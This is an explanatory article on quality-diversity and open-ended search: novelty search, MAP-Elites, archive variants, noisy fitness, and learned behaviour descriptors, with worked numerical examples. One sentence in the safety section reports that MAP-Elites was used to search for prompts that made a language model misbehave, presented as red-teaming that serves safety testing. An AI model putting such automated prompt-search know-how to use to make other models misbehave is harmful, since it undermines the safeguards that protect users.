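# Quality-diversity search, open-ended algorithms and AI safety

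## Why search for many good solutions instead of one

Quality-diversity search is a family of optimisation methods that look for a large collection of solutions that are all good at a task but behave differently from one another. Ordinary optimisation looks for a single best solution. Quality-diversity methods come from evolutionary computation, which improves candidate solutions by copying them with random changes and selecting among the copies. Engineers now use them in robotics, video games, software testing and scheduling. *A survey on Quality-Diversity optimization* (Qin, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) counted 716 publications on the subject from 2015 to 2024, more than half of them from 2022 onwards.

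### One robot, many gaits

A simulated six-legged robot needs a policy to determine, many times a second, how each leg moves. A policy is a rule, often a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. Searching for a policy means searching for good values of its parameters, the adjustable numbers it contains.

An engineer who wants a fast robot can run each candidate policy in the simulator for a few seconds and record how far forward the robot gets. That distance is the policy's fitness, a measure of how well a solution performs its task (also called quality). Ordinary optimisation adjusts a policy's parameters until the fitness stops rising, then returns the best policy found.

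A robot that has to get around a room needs more than a single fast gait. It also has to turn, back up and go slowly, as Cully and Demiris (2017) point out in *Quality and Diversity Optimization*. And a gait that works in the simulator may fail on the real robot, so it helps to have others to try. Quality-diversity search therefore records both how well each solution performs and its behaviour descriptor, a short list of measurements or categories that describes how it behaves. For the walking robot, the descriptor might be its two coordinates after three seconds, or the share of time each of its six feet touches the ground, which distinguishes gaits that use the legs differently.

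The third ingredient is the archive, the set of solutions that a search keeps and draws parents from. Suppose the descriptor is the robot's final position, and fitness increases as the error in its final heading decreases. The archive already holds a policy that ends one metre ahead with an error of 20 degrees. A new policy ends at nearly the same spot with an error of 5 degrees, so it replaces the old one. Another ends half a metre to the left with an error of 40 degrees. Despite this large error, the archive keeps the policy because no stored policy ends there, and replaces it only when the search finds a better one for that spot.

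Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, write the goal as follows. For every descriptor value b, find the parameters θ with the highest fitness f among those that produce that behaviour:

θ*(b) = arg max f(θ), subject to b(θ) = b

Searching for each behaviour separately can waste useful discoveries, because nobody knows which behaviour a set of parameters will produce until the simulator has run it. A search for a forward gait would discard an excellent right turn found by chance, whereas a search for the whole collection keeps the turn and may later modify it into another behaviour. For an early method of this kind, Cully and Demiris report that building the collection in one run was at least five times faster than optimising each gait separately, and about ten times more accurate.

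### When the objective points the wrong way

Even if you want only one solution, searching for many may be the better way to find it.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this with a simulated robot in a maze. A neural network steered the robot using distance sensors and a rough compass that pointed to the goal. The closer the robot was to the goal when time ran out, the higher the network's fitness. The harder of the two mazes had dead ends that ran towards the goal, while the only route to the goal first led away from it. A network that drives the robot into a dead end scores well, and small changes that make the robot back out lower the score, so selection removes them and the search gets stuck.

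They call an objective deceptive when following it steers the search away from the solution. Their everyday example is the woven finger trap. Trying to free the fingers by pulling them apart tightens the trap, so one has to push them together first. Pushing together is a stepping stone, a solution that is useful because it leads to a better one, whatever its own fitness. In the maze, a policy that turns away from the goal and gets round the first wall is also a stepping stone, but the fitness function doesn't reward it. A designer could reward each stage of the route separately, but that requires knowing the route. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) notes that stepping stones need not increasingly resemble the final solution, and that nobody knows in advance which solutions are stepping stones.

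Lehman and Stanley's answer, novelty search, drops the objective. It rewards a policy for behaving differently from the policies that came before it. The novelty of a solution x is its average distance to its k nearest neighbours in descriptor space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the nearest recorded behaviour, μ₂ the next nearest, and so on. The neighbours come from the current population and an archive of past behaviours. A solution enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a set threshold. Later solutions with the same behaviour then receive less reward.

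A small case shows the arithmetic. Let the descriptor be the robot's final position and let k be 2. The recorded positions are (1, 1), near the start, and (8, 2) and (9, 3), both inside a dead end. The goal is at (12, 2), on the far side of the wall. One new policy ends at (9, 2), in the dead end with the others. Its two nearest neighbours are each 1 unit away, so its novelty is (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Another wanders off to (5, 6). Its nearest neighbours are (8, 2) and (9, 3), each 5 units away, so its novelty is 5. Fitness ranks the two the other way round, since the first policy ends 3 units from the goal and the second about 8. (The maze experiments used squared distances, which would make the novelty scores 1 and 25.)

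On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, compared with 3 for fitness-guided search and 4 for choosing parents at random. The fitness measure was therefore no better than no guidance. All three used the same underlying algorithm and settings, and differed only in the reward. In a second experiment, a simulated two-legged walker had 15 seconds to get as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the best walkers from novelty search averaged 4.04 metres, against 2.88 for fitness-guided search. This is probably because rewarding distance early on favours walkers that fall forwards as far as possible. Novelty search rewards new ways of falling, but once it has found the easy ones, a walker has to stay upright to do something different.

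Novelty search does not have to try every policy, because a great many policies produce the same behaviour and a walled maze has only so many places to end up. Most of its advantage disappears without the walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, novelty search solved the maze in only 5 of 100 runs, not significantly better than the 2 of 100 for fitness-based search. A robot could always end somewhere new by drifting further into the empty space outside, without learning anything about corridors. Novelty search also does not reward improving a solution once it has found one. Lehman and Stanley did not claim that it is better than objective-based search in general. Their results support the narrower claim that, on deceptive problems with a limited range of possible behaviours, rewarding progress towards the objective can be a poor way to reach it. Deceptive mazes remain a standard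 test, used for instance in *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026).

### From novelty search to MAP-Elites

Lehman and Stanley first described novelty search in 2008. It had no measure of how good a solution was, so it fails on some problems. If the aim is to find a variety of body shapes for a walking creature, a search that looks only for new shapes will fill up with creatures that cannot move.

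Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, argued that rewarding novelty and fitness together fails because some body shapes are better suited to speed than others. If all creatures compete on one scale, the search spends most of its effort on the favoured shape, and a promising tall, light creature loses to a middling one of medium build. Their method, novelty search with local competition, therefore scores each creature by how many of its 15 nearest neighbours in shape it outperforms. The shape descriptor was height, mass and number of active joints, and fitness was distance travelled.

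The experiment compared four reward schemes. Novelty alone produced varied bodies that did not work. Fitness alone, and novelty with global competition, generally converged on a single body plan in each run. Novelty with local competition typically kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged movers in the same population, and it came closest to the best known fitness for each kind of body. However, novelty with global competition found the fastest creatures overall. When the population size is fixed, exploring unusual bodies leaves less effort for improving the best one.

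Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, simplified the idea. Their algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides the descriptor space into cells and keeps the fittest solution found so far in each cell, called its elite. Competition is local because a new solution competes only with the elite in its own cell. In one test, on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns, MAP-Elites beat a conventional evolutionary algorithm even at finding the single best network, though Mouret and Clune described the draft's data as preliminary. They also found some direct evidence about stepping stones. When they traced the ancestry of four randomly chosen elites, the lines of descent often ran through many distant regions of the descriptor space.

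A conference paper introduced the name "quality diversity" the same year. Pugh, Soros and Stanley (2016) then set out the general aim in *Quality Diversity*, which is to find a maximally diverse collection of solutions where each performs as well as possible for its kind. They consider all regions of the behaviour space equally important, including those where even the best solution is mediocre.

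### Two things that look similar

Multi-objective optimisation also returns a set of solutions. It takes two or more quantities that the user wants to improve, such as speed and energy saving, and looks for the best trade-offs between them. A solution belongs to the result, the Pareto front, only if no other solution is at least as good on every quantity and better on at least one. A slow, wasteful left turn is therefore dropped if some forward gait is faster and uses less energy. Quality-diversity search keeps the left turn if it is the best one available, because it treats turning left as a description of the gait rather than a quantity to maximise.

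Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization*, turn a quality-diversity problem into a multi-objective one by creating thousands of objectives, each tied to a target behaviour. A solution scores well on an objective if it has high fitness and behaves much like the target, and a small set of solutions must cover all the targets between them. The two approaches therefore differ more in what the user asks for than in the mathematics available. This overlap also complicates claims about which approach solves problems better. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (2024) collects many experiments in which quality-diversity methods found better single solutions than conventional search. However, *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity Maintenance?* (2023)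 argues that such comparisons are often unfair, because the quality-diversity method is given information about every dimension of behaviour, while the competing method is given either a single combined diversity score, if it is multi-objective, or no diversity information, if it is single-objective.

A simpler way to get several policies is to repeat the training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the starting parameters and the random events during training. This yields some variety. *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) found that larger populations of agents behaved more diversely even though training did not reward variety. Still, different parameters do not guarantee different behaviour, and training runs with the same reward can all produce the same strategy.

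*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two groups of eight policies on the Atari game Seaquest. The policies in one group trained independently, while those in the other trained under an added pressure to behave differently from one another. Every independent policy patrolled near the sea floor. In four of five repetitions, the best policy in the diverse group worked just below the surface and outscored every independent one. A quality-diversity method with an archive of 1,000 cells covered the range of behaviours broadly, but its policies scored far below the others.

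### Open-ended search and two questions about safety

All the methods so far work on a problem that someone chose in advance. Open-ended search is meant to keep producing new and learnable things without a final goal, and it may invent new problems as well as new solutions. It is modeled on natural evolution, which has never had a target and is still going. Lehman and Stanley proposed defining open-endedness as the continual production of novelty, so any search with a novelty measure would qualify. They also saw a weakness in this definition, because a maze search could meet it by forever finding policies that end in almost the same place as the last one, which would be of no interest. Later definitions require more than novelty.

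These methods are now used for more than mazes. According to LORIA's *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, Meta used MAP-Elites to find prompts that made its Llama 3 language model misbehave, and Google used it in AlphaEvolve, a system that discovers new mathematical results. Searches like Meta's might make other systems safer. An optimiser that looks for the worst failure may return the same one many times, whereas a search for varied failures could show how many kinds there are. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies this idea to trained policies.

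The other question is whether the searches are safe to run. The designer of a novelty search chooses what counts as different, but cannot predict which behaviours the search will find or how it will find them. This unpredictability is harmless in a simulated maze, and it is why the method works. It is less obviously harmless when the candidates are programs that can act on real computers and rewrite their own code.

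## How MAP-Elites builds and updates its archive

The user gives MAP-Elites a fitness function, a behaviour descriptor and a division of the descriptor space into cells. The algorithm then repeats a short loop, often millions of times. Unlike novelty search, it has no population besides the archive, which supplies the parents during the search and is the final output.

### The loop

The basic version from Mouret and Clune works like this:

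```
archive = empty
for round = 1 to I:
    if round <= G:
        x = random solution                      # seed
    else:
        parent = random elite from the archive   # pick a parent
        x = randomly altered copy of parent      # vary
    f, b = fitness and descriptor of x           # evaluate
    c = the cell that contains b                 # find the cell
    if c is empty or f > fitness of elite in c:
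        archive[c] = x                           # keep
    else:
        throw x away                             # discard
return archive
```

The first G rounds seed the archive with random solutions. After that, every candidate is an altered copy of an elite. Each elite is equally likely to become a parent, so a slow gait in a corner of the grid is copied as often as the fastest gait in the archive. The simplest variation operator adds a small random number to each parameter, but much better operators exist.

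One trial run measures both a solution's fitness and its descriptor. Finding the solution's cell then takes a single lookup, whereas novelty search has to compute distances to other solutions. The search can't aim at a particular cell, because only the trial run shows how a solution behaves. Mouret and Clune note that if one could step directly from cell to cell, exhaustive search could replace MAP-Elites.

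Some cells may never be filled, either because no solution with that behaviour exists or because the search failed to find one. You cannot tell which from the archive alone.

### A worked example

Take a two-legged walker whose fitness is its speed, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The descriptor is the share of time each foot touches the ground. Dividing each share into quarters gives a grid of 4 by 4 cells. Suppose the search has found five elites so far:

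| Left foot on ground | Right foot 0–25% | Right foot 25–50% | Right foot 50–75% | Right foot 75–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75–100% | 0.3 | – | – | – |
| 50–75% | – | 0.6 | 0.9 | – |
| 25–50% | – | 0.4 | 0.8 | – |
| 0–25% | – | – | – | – |

Coverage, the share of cells that hold a solution, is 5/16, or about 31%. The QD-score, the sum of the fitness of all elites, is 0.4 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.3 + 0.8 = 3.0.

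The next candidate hops on its right foot and has a fitness of 0.2, lower than any elite's. It belongs in the bottom right cell, which is empty, so MAP-Elites adds it to the archive. Coverage rises to 6/16 and the QD-score to 3.2.

A second candidate, with a fitness of 0.7, lands in the cell holding the solution with a fitness of 0.6 and replaces that solution. Coverage stays at 6/16, and the QD-score rises by 0.1 to 3.3.

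A third candidate has a fitness of 0.85 and lands in the cell whose elite has a fitness of 0.9. It is faster than the other five elites, but the algorithm discards it because a candidate competes only with the elite in its own cell. Coverage stays at 6/16 and QD-score at 3.3.

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm with room for six solutions would instead have kept the 0.85 solution and dropped its worst member, the right-footed hopper. Coverage of the same grid would then have fallen to 5/16, and the QD-score, counting only the best solution in each cell, to 3.1.

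### What the two measures hide

The QD-score combines quality and variety, so different archives can have the same score. Ten elites with a fitness of 0.3 each add up to 3.0, the same as the five above. Researchers therefore usually report coverage and the best single fitness alongside the QD-score.

Coverage stops being informative once the grid is full. *Discrete Gene Crossover Accelerates Solution Discovery in Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (Hutchinson, Herrmann and Smith, 2026) compared four variation operators on a simulated running robot. Three filled every cell in all 20 runs, but their average QD-scores ranged from 2.18 to 2.27 million. Definitions of coverage also vary. Mouret and Clune divide the number of filled cells by the number that can be filled, which gives a higher figure than dividing by all cells.

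If fitness can be negative, as when it is minus the error in a robot's heading, filling an empty cell could lower the QD-score. The usual remedy is to add a constant to every fitness value so that none is negative. If the constant is large, though, the score mostly measures coverage. Adding 10 to each fitness in the example would raise the starting score from 3.0 to 53.0. The slow hopper would then add 10.2, while replacing the 0.6 with the 0.7 would still add only 0.1. In a simulated arm task in *From Admission to Retention* (Calamita, Ferrari and colleagues, 2026), the constant was so large that the QD-score and coverage carried the same information to within one part in ten million.

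### Archives for many dimensions

A grid becomes unwieldy as the descriptor gains dimensions. With one dimension per foot, four intervals per dimension give 16 cells for a two-footed walker but 4,096 for a six-footed robot, and ten intervals give the six-footed robot a million. Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret (2016), in *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations*, let the user fix the number of cells instead. Their method spreads that many centre points evenly over the descriptor space and assigns each solution to the Voronoi cell of its nearest centre. The rest of the loop stays the same.

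Voronoi cells keep the archive small, but the user still has to know the limits of the descriptor space in advance, and many cells may cover descriptors that no solution can have. *Dominated Novelty Search* (Bahlous-Boldi, Janmohamed and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maze robot whose descriptor is its position at 30 moments. This descriptor has 60 dimensions, and most combinations of positions are impossible because a robot can't be in the bottom left corner at one moment and the top right at the next. Cells that cover only impossible combinations stay empty, which leaves fewer cells for real solutions.

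Unstructured archives use a minimum distance between solutions instead of cells. A new solution enters if it is farther than this distance from every solution in the archive. Otherwise, it competes with its nearest neighbour.

The archive in novelty search with local competition never replaced a solution, so it kept the first example of each behaviour even when a better one turned up. Later versions let a fitter solution replace its neighbour, but Cully and Demiris describe how this can erode the archive's borders. Suppose a robot's sharpest turn has a fitness of 0.5. A slightly gentler turn with a fitness of 0.6 falls within the minimum distance of it and replaces it, and an even gentler turn may later replace that one. If good fitness is easier to reach in the middle of the descriptor space, the archive gradually loses solutions at the edges. One remedy is to require the new solution to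 be more novel as well as fitter. The minimum distance is also hard to set, because the best value differs widely between tasks.

Dominated novelty search does without both cells and a minimum distance. It gives each solution a score, its average distance to the k nearest solutions that are fitter than it:

score(i) = (1/k) · [dist(i, j₁) + … + dist(i, jₖ)]

Here j₁ to jₖ are the k nearest solutions that are fitter than i. After each batch of offspring, the algorithm ranks old and new solutions together and keeps the N with the highest scores. The fittest solution has no fitter solutions to compare with, so it gets an infinite score and always stays.

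In an example with k = 1, the archive has room for two gaits and the descriptor is the distance walked. Gait A ends at 0 metres with a fitness of 0.9, B at 1 metre with 0.8, and C at 6 metres with 0.3. B is 1 metre from the nearest fitter gait, A, so it scores 1. C is 5 metres from B, so it scores 5. The archive keeps A and C, although B is much fitter than C. If gait D then ends at 7 metres with a fitness of 0.5, it scores 7 and C's score drops to 1, so D replaces C.

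Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues point out that MAP-Elites fits the same scheme. Its scoring rule leaves the fitness of the best solution in each cell unchanged and sets the fitness of all others to minus infinity. On this view, quality-diversity methods differ from ordinary evolutionary algorithms in the rule that determines which solutions compete with each other.

They ran each experiment ten times and measured all archives on a separate, randomly drawn set of cells, so that methods without cells could be compared fairly with MAP-Elites. Dominated novelty search beat MAP-Elites on a two-legged walker, which cannot keep both feet off the ground all the time, and on a four-legged robot among obstacles. The two methods did about equally well on the same four-legged robot in open space, where a grid over final positions fits well. In the maze, dominated novelty search beat MAP-Elites at every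 number of recorded positions tried, up to 30. It also works when a neural network learns the descriptor during the search, so nobody can draw a grid beforehand.

### Lucky solutions

The loop runs each candidate only once, which is a problem when the same policy can score differently from run to run. A cell keeps the highest fitness measured in it, and the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) warn in *Enhancing MAP-Elites with Multiple Parallel Evolution Strategies* that simply evaluating more solutions can mislead the search further.

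Suppose each run adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 100 solutions with a true fitness of 0.6 compete for one cell. Their highest score will average about 0.85. A better solution, with a true fitness of 0.75, then has to score above 0.85 in its only run to replace the worse one in the cell, and it will do so only about one time in six.

Luck can also affect the measured descriptor. A gait that normally walks straight ahead might slip once, end up to the left and fill an empty cell there. A robot that later picks this gait to go left will walk straight ahead instead. Because of both kinds of luck, the stored figures overstate coverage and the QD-score, and only running the elites again shows by how much.

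The most common remedy is to run each candidate N times and use the average fitness and descriptor. In the example, 25 runs per candidate cut the standard deviation from 0.1 to 0.02. The best of the 100 averages is then about 0.65, and the solution with a true fitness of 0.75 wins almost every time. This takes 25 times as many runs, which is practical in a fast simulator but not on a real robot.

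A deep grid avoids the extra runs by storing several solutions in each cell. The algorithm always adds a new solution to its cell, replacing a random one if the cell is full, so a lucky score can't keep a solution there permanently. Solutions that belong in a cell tend to produce offspring that also fall in it, and these offspring gradually fill the cell. However, the archive has to store many more solutions, and someone still has to choose one per cell at the end.

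Flageat and colleagues instead changed how the search produces candidates. Their method tests 512 slightly altered copies of a solution to estimate which change would improve it, so one lucky run has little influence on the estimate. With the same total number of runs, it outperformed repeated sampling in noisy tasks, and its archives were about as reproducible. It also needs many runs, with 16,384 required to produce 32 offspring.

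### When an archive provably helps

In *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization*, Qian, Xue and Wang prove that for some problems, keeping solutions like the slow hopper in the walker example helps even if you only want the fittest solution. They compare MAP-Elites with a plain evolutionary algorithm that stores the same number of solutions and uses the same random start and mutation. In MAP-Elites, a new solution competes with the occupant of its cell, while in the plain algorithm it replaces the worst member of the whole population if it is fitter. They measure the expected number of fitness evaluations each algorithm needs to find a good enough solution.

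The first problem is to choose at most k items out of n, where each added item is worth less the more you already have. Choosing where to put k sensors is an example, because part of the area a new sensor covers is already covered by the others. The descriptor is the number of items chosen, so cell i holds the best set of i items found so far.

The proof follows the archive from cell to cell. It starts from the empty set, which the search reaches fairly quickly by removing items. For any set with fewer than k items, there is some item that closes at least 1/k of the gap to the best possible value. A good set of i items is therefore only one addition away from a good set of i + 1. The search picks the right parent with a probability of at least 1/(n + 1), and adds exactly the right item with a probability of at least 1/(en), where e is about 2.718. One step up takes at most en(n + 1) evaluations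 on average, or about 27,500 for 100 items. After k steps, the value has reached at least this share of the best possible:

1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ ≥ 1 − 1/e ≈ 63%

The search takes on the order of n²(log n + k) evaluations. No algorithm can guarantee a larger share for this class of problems in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

The plain algorithm has no such protection. Suppose a network has 300 points in two groups, one of 105 and one of 195, and every point in one group is linked to every point in the other. The task is to choose 105 points that touch as many links as possible. The smaller group touches all 20,475 links, while any 105 points from the larger group touch only 11,025. Exchanging one of those 105 for a point from the smaller group loses 14 links, and at least 16 must be exchanged at once to raise the total above 11,025. The plain algorithm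 gets stuck if its population fills up with sets drawn only from the larger group. MAP-Elites also keeps the best set of one point, which comes from the smaller group because each point there touches 195 links. It can then add points from that group one at a time until it has them all.

On networks like this one, the plain algorithm's expected time to get beyond roughly half the best value grows exponentially with the number of points. This expected time is an average over all runs, and the proof combines a tiny chance of falling into the trap early with an enormous time to escape, so it does not show that a typical run gets stuck.

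In the second problem, each set has a weight, and the goal is to find a collection of sets that covers all m elements with the lowest total weight. The descriptor is the number of elements a collection covers. MAP-Elites finds a collection in polynomial time whose weight is at most ln m + 1 times the minimum. On some instances, the plain algorithm needs exponential expected time to get below 2ᵐ⁺¹/m times the minimum. With 20 elements, these factors are about 4 and 105,000.

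Both results depend on a descriptor whose values mark successive steps toward the solution. So does a result in *Runtime Analysis of Quality Diversity Algorithms* (2023) on connecting all points of a network using links with the lowest total weight. The descriptor there is the number of pieces that are still separate. An engineer working on a walking robot usually has no such descriptor. Qian, Xue and Wang also built their proofs on earlier ones for a similar multi-objective algorithm. The theory therefore supports protecting partial solutions of every size, and MAP-Elites is one way to do that.

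### Do archives supply better stepping stones?

For problems without a known sequence of stepping stones, the evidence comes from experiments. One test uses images that people bred on a computer by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A search that rewards similarity to such an image tends to fail to reproduce it, because the image's ancestors often looked nothing like it. Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, gave this task to a quality-diversity search and an objective-based search, and the quality-diversity search matched the images far better. This supports the stepping-stone claim indirectly, through the final result, and researchers already knew that the task was hard for objective-based search.

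Nordmoen and colleagues studied the ancestors of evolved robots in *MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020). They evolved the bodies and controllers of modular robots with three methods: one that rewarded only performance, one that added diversity as a second objective, and MAP-Elites. MAP-Elites found the best walker and was the only method that consistently found solutions for every kind of body. The ancestors of its robots were also more diverse and performed better than those in the other searches, and its population recovered better after a move to harder terrain.

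Mouret and Clune cite a 2015 experiment that tested this more directly by searching for each cell's solution separately. MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than the separate searches did. Mouret and Clune's own ancestry data suggest how solutions in one cell lead to better ones in another. Most elites had a parent from the same region of the map, and none of those sampled had a parent more than halfway across it. But many good elites came from a parent a medium distance away, which a search confined to one small region would not have had.

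Keeping as many stepping stones as possible does not always help the search. Cully and Demiris describe an experiment that deleted all but 10 solutions in a MAP-Elites archive every 100,000 generations. In some set-ups, the search then filled 20% more cells and average quality rose by 50%. Mass extinction may favour solutions whose descendants spread quickly into empty cells. If so, a stepping stone's value depends partly on how readily it changes, which neither its fitness nor its cell shows.

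Tracing ancestors also has a weakness, because every ancestor of a good solution looks like a stepping stone, even ones that many others could have replaced. In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites*, Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues (2025) instead represent the whole search as a network and look for solutions that lie between many others.

### Choosing parents and keeping offspring

Picking parents at random becomes less efficient as the archive grows. With 10,000 elites, each is picked on average once every 10,000 rounds, however promising it is. Cully and Demiris tried favouring parents whose earlier offspring had entered the archive. Selecting parents by this "curiosity score" outperformed all the other selection methods they tested. However, the score is based on past offspring, so it gives no information about a new solution.

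Calamita and colleagues asked whether anything known about a solution before it reproduces predicts how well its offspring will do. They used dominated novelty search, which ranks every solution again in each generation to decide which ones survive. In a grid archive, an elite loses its place only when a fitter solution lands in its cell. They ran experiments on a simulated arm and two walking robots, with archives of 256, 1,024 and 4,096 solutions and 10,000 generations per run. They recorded which offspring entered the archive and which were still there 1,000 generations later.

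Parents whose offspring entered the archive tended to differ from parents whose offspring stayed in it, and sometimes had opposite traits. The difference was clearest in lineage depth, the number of reproduction steps back to a random ancestor. In archives of size 1,024, parents with short lineages were more likely to have offspring that entered, while parents with long lineages were more likely to have offspring that stayed. The link between long lineages and lasting offspring was stronger in larger archives, where solutions are replaced more slowly.

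Choosing parents by lineage length did not help. On the four-legged robot, with an archive of 1,024 places, favouring parents with long lineages gave a QD-score of 3.13 million, and favouring short lineages gave almost the same. Picking parents at random gave 3.16 million, and all the differences were within the normal variation between runs. Favouring fit parents did no better than random picking. When the top-ranked parent was about 7 times as likely to reproduce as the bottom one, the result matched random picking. When it was about 22,000 times as likely, the QD-score in the largest archive fell by 64% and coverage fell from almost 100% to 52%, while the best fitness hardly changed. That second setting is extreme, so the result is weak evidence about selection pressures between the two.

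A prediction about single offspring may not be enough to improve a whole archive. If every parent is of the favoured type, their offspring compete for the same places. How much each added offspring improves the archive also matters. Hutchinson and colleagues found that, after the first thousand or so generations, their four variation operators added similar numbers of offspring to the archive. But the best operator, which also swapped blocks of parameters between two parents, gained 21% more QD-score per added offspring than the standard one.

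Changing the survival rule also made results worse. Calamita and colleagues mixed in a second measure of crowding, the distance to solutions evaluated earlier in the search. With a weight of a quarter for this measure, the final QD-score was 1% to 4% lower, depending on the task. When it replaced the original score entirely, the final QD-score was 21% to 39% lower. These tests cover only one kind of archive and one variation operator, so a grid might respond differently.

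## Deciding which differences in behaviour count

An archive tells behaviours apart only by their descriptors, however different two solutions look to an observer. The choice of descriptor therefore decides what "diverse" means in a given search. (Papers also call descriptors features, measures, outcomes or behaviour characteristics, as Qin and colleagues note.)

### Two descriptors for one walking robot

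The researchers behind *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014) tried two descriptors on a six-legged robot, each a list of six numbers. The main one is the share of time each leg touches the ground. If Cᵢ(t) is 1 when leg i is on the ground at time step t and 0 when it is in the air, then over T time steps:

bᵢ = (1/T) · [Cᵢ(1) + Cᵢ(2) + … + Cᵢ(T)]

Rounding each share to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1 gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells.

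The alternative ignores the legs and describes how the body tilts and turns. For each of three angles (pitch, roll and yaw), it gives the share of time the angle is above 0.9 degrees and the share of time it is below −0.9 degrees.

Suppose a search finds these three gaits, with fitness equal to the distance covered in five seconds:

| Gait | Distance | Legs on the ground | Body |
|---|---|---|---|
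| Steady | 1.5 m | each leg half the time | level and straight |
| Swaying | 1.2 m | each leg half the time | rolls left and right |
| Five-legged | 0.9 m | one leg never, the others more than half the time | level and straight |

With the leg descriptor, the steady and swaying gaits compete for one cell, so the archive keeps the steady and five-legged gaits. With the body descriptor, the steady gait competes with the five-legged one, so the archive keeps the steady and swaying gaits. If the robot later breaks a leg, only the first archive has a gait that doesn't use that leg. You can't tell from either archive that a third gait existed.

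### Measurements chosen by hand

Hand-made descriptors use quantities the designer knows how to measure, such as positions or contact times. They take little computation, and it is easy to see what each cell means. But the designer has to think of the right quantity. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (Grillotti and Cully, 2021) gives the example of a robot pushing an object. If the descriptor is the object's final position, the search looks for different end points but not for different routes to them. A shot that bounces off a wall then competes with a straight shot to the same spot.

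Some problems have no obvious quantity to measure. Qin and colleagues count this among the obstacles to wider use, especially in problems with many constraints, such as those where tasks share limited resources or must happen in a certain order.

A quantity can also be easy to measure without capturing the differences that matter. *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* trained groups of five language models on maths problems. The training pushed the members of each group apart on four features of their correct solutions: the amount of Python code, self-checking, mathematical typesetting, and formatting such as lists. For one base model, the effective number of distinct styles in the group was 2.57, against 1.03 for models trained independently. A simple classifier could tell which member had written a solution 81% of the time, against 53% for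 the independent models. But the members differed mostly in presentation rather than strategy. Each was about one percentage point less accurate than the independent models, and the group as a whole solved only as many problems as the independent group.

### Descriptors learned from recordings

AURORA, the method of Grillotti and Cully, starts from a recording of what happened, such as a camera image. It turns the recording into a descriptor using an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input into a few numbers and rebuild the input from them. By default, AURORA compresses the 12,288 numbers in a 64 by 64 pixel colour image to 10. To rebuild the image from so few numbers, the network has to keep the features that vary most between recordings.

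AURORA's search fills the archive using the network's current descriptors. AURORA then trains the network on the recordings of all solutions in the archive and recomputes their descriptors. These updates happen after rounds 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, at growing intervals because the archive changes less and less.

Each update can stretch or shrink the distances between solutions, so a fixed minimum distance would not work. AURORA instead adjusts the minimum distance d to keep the archive near a target size N, where K is a small constant:

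d ← d · [1 + K · (archive size − N)]

Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a maze robot, a six-legged robot and a robot arm that strikes a puck, with 20 runs per method. The comparison method used the final position of the robot or puck as a hand-made descriptor. AURORA covered the final positions almost as well on all three tasks without being given them as a descriptor. In the puck task, its solutions were less fit than the comparison method's, but it found more varied routes to each position. Its six-legged robots also ended in a wider range of postures, and in some runs they learned to roll onto their backs. When AURORA's descriptor had only two numbers, it still captured position but lost much of this variety in posture.

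AURORA has no grid. Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis (2025), in *Vector Quantized-Elites*, present a method, VQ-Elites, that learns one. Their network contains a codebook, a list of points in descriptor space, and matches each compressed recording z to the nearest point c. Each point is the centre of a cell, as in a Voronoi archive, but training moves the points to where real behaviours lie. The network minimises this sum:

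L = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖sg[z] − c‖² + β‖z − sg[c]‖²

Here x is the recording and x̂ is the rebuilt version, so ‖x − x̂‖² measures what the compression loses. The notation sg[·] means training treats the value inside as fixed. The middle term moves the codebook point towards the compressed recording, and the last term moves the compressed recording towards the codebook point, with a strength set by β.

They compared the methods over ten runs on a wheeled robot that had to reach all parts of an arena. In an open arena, MAP-Elites with a hand-made grid had the best QD-score. In an L-shaped arena, many cells of the hand-made grid covered places the robot could not reach, and VQ-Elites scored best. On a seven-jointed arm, VQ-Elites and MAP-Elites had the same coverage until the researchers restricted some joints, and then VQ-Elites did better. They call this result highly predictable, because the hand-made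 grid did not reflect the restrictions. They also could not reproduce AURORA's published results with the original settings, and it did well in the arenas only after they modified it.

Both methods still depend on someone choosing what to record. VQ-Elites was given only an image of the wheeled robot's last position, so it could not learn to tell different routes apart. The network also favours features that help it rebuild the recording. In an image, those features change many pixels, whereas a gripper closing a little too far changes very few.

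### Learning from similarity judgements

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, use human judgement to decide which differences matter. Their method, QDHF, presents three solutions and asks whether the second or the third is more like the first. It then adjusts the descriptors to fit the answers. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the descriptors and the answer is "the second", the loss is:

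L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃))

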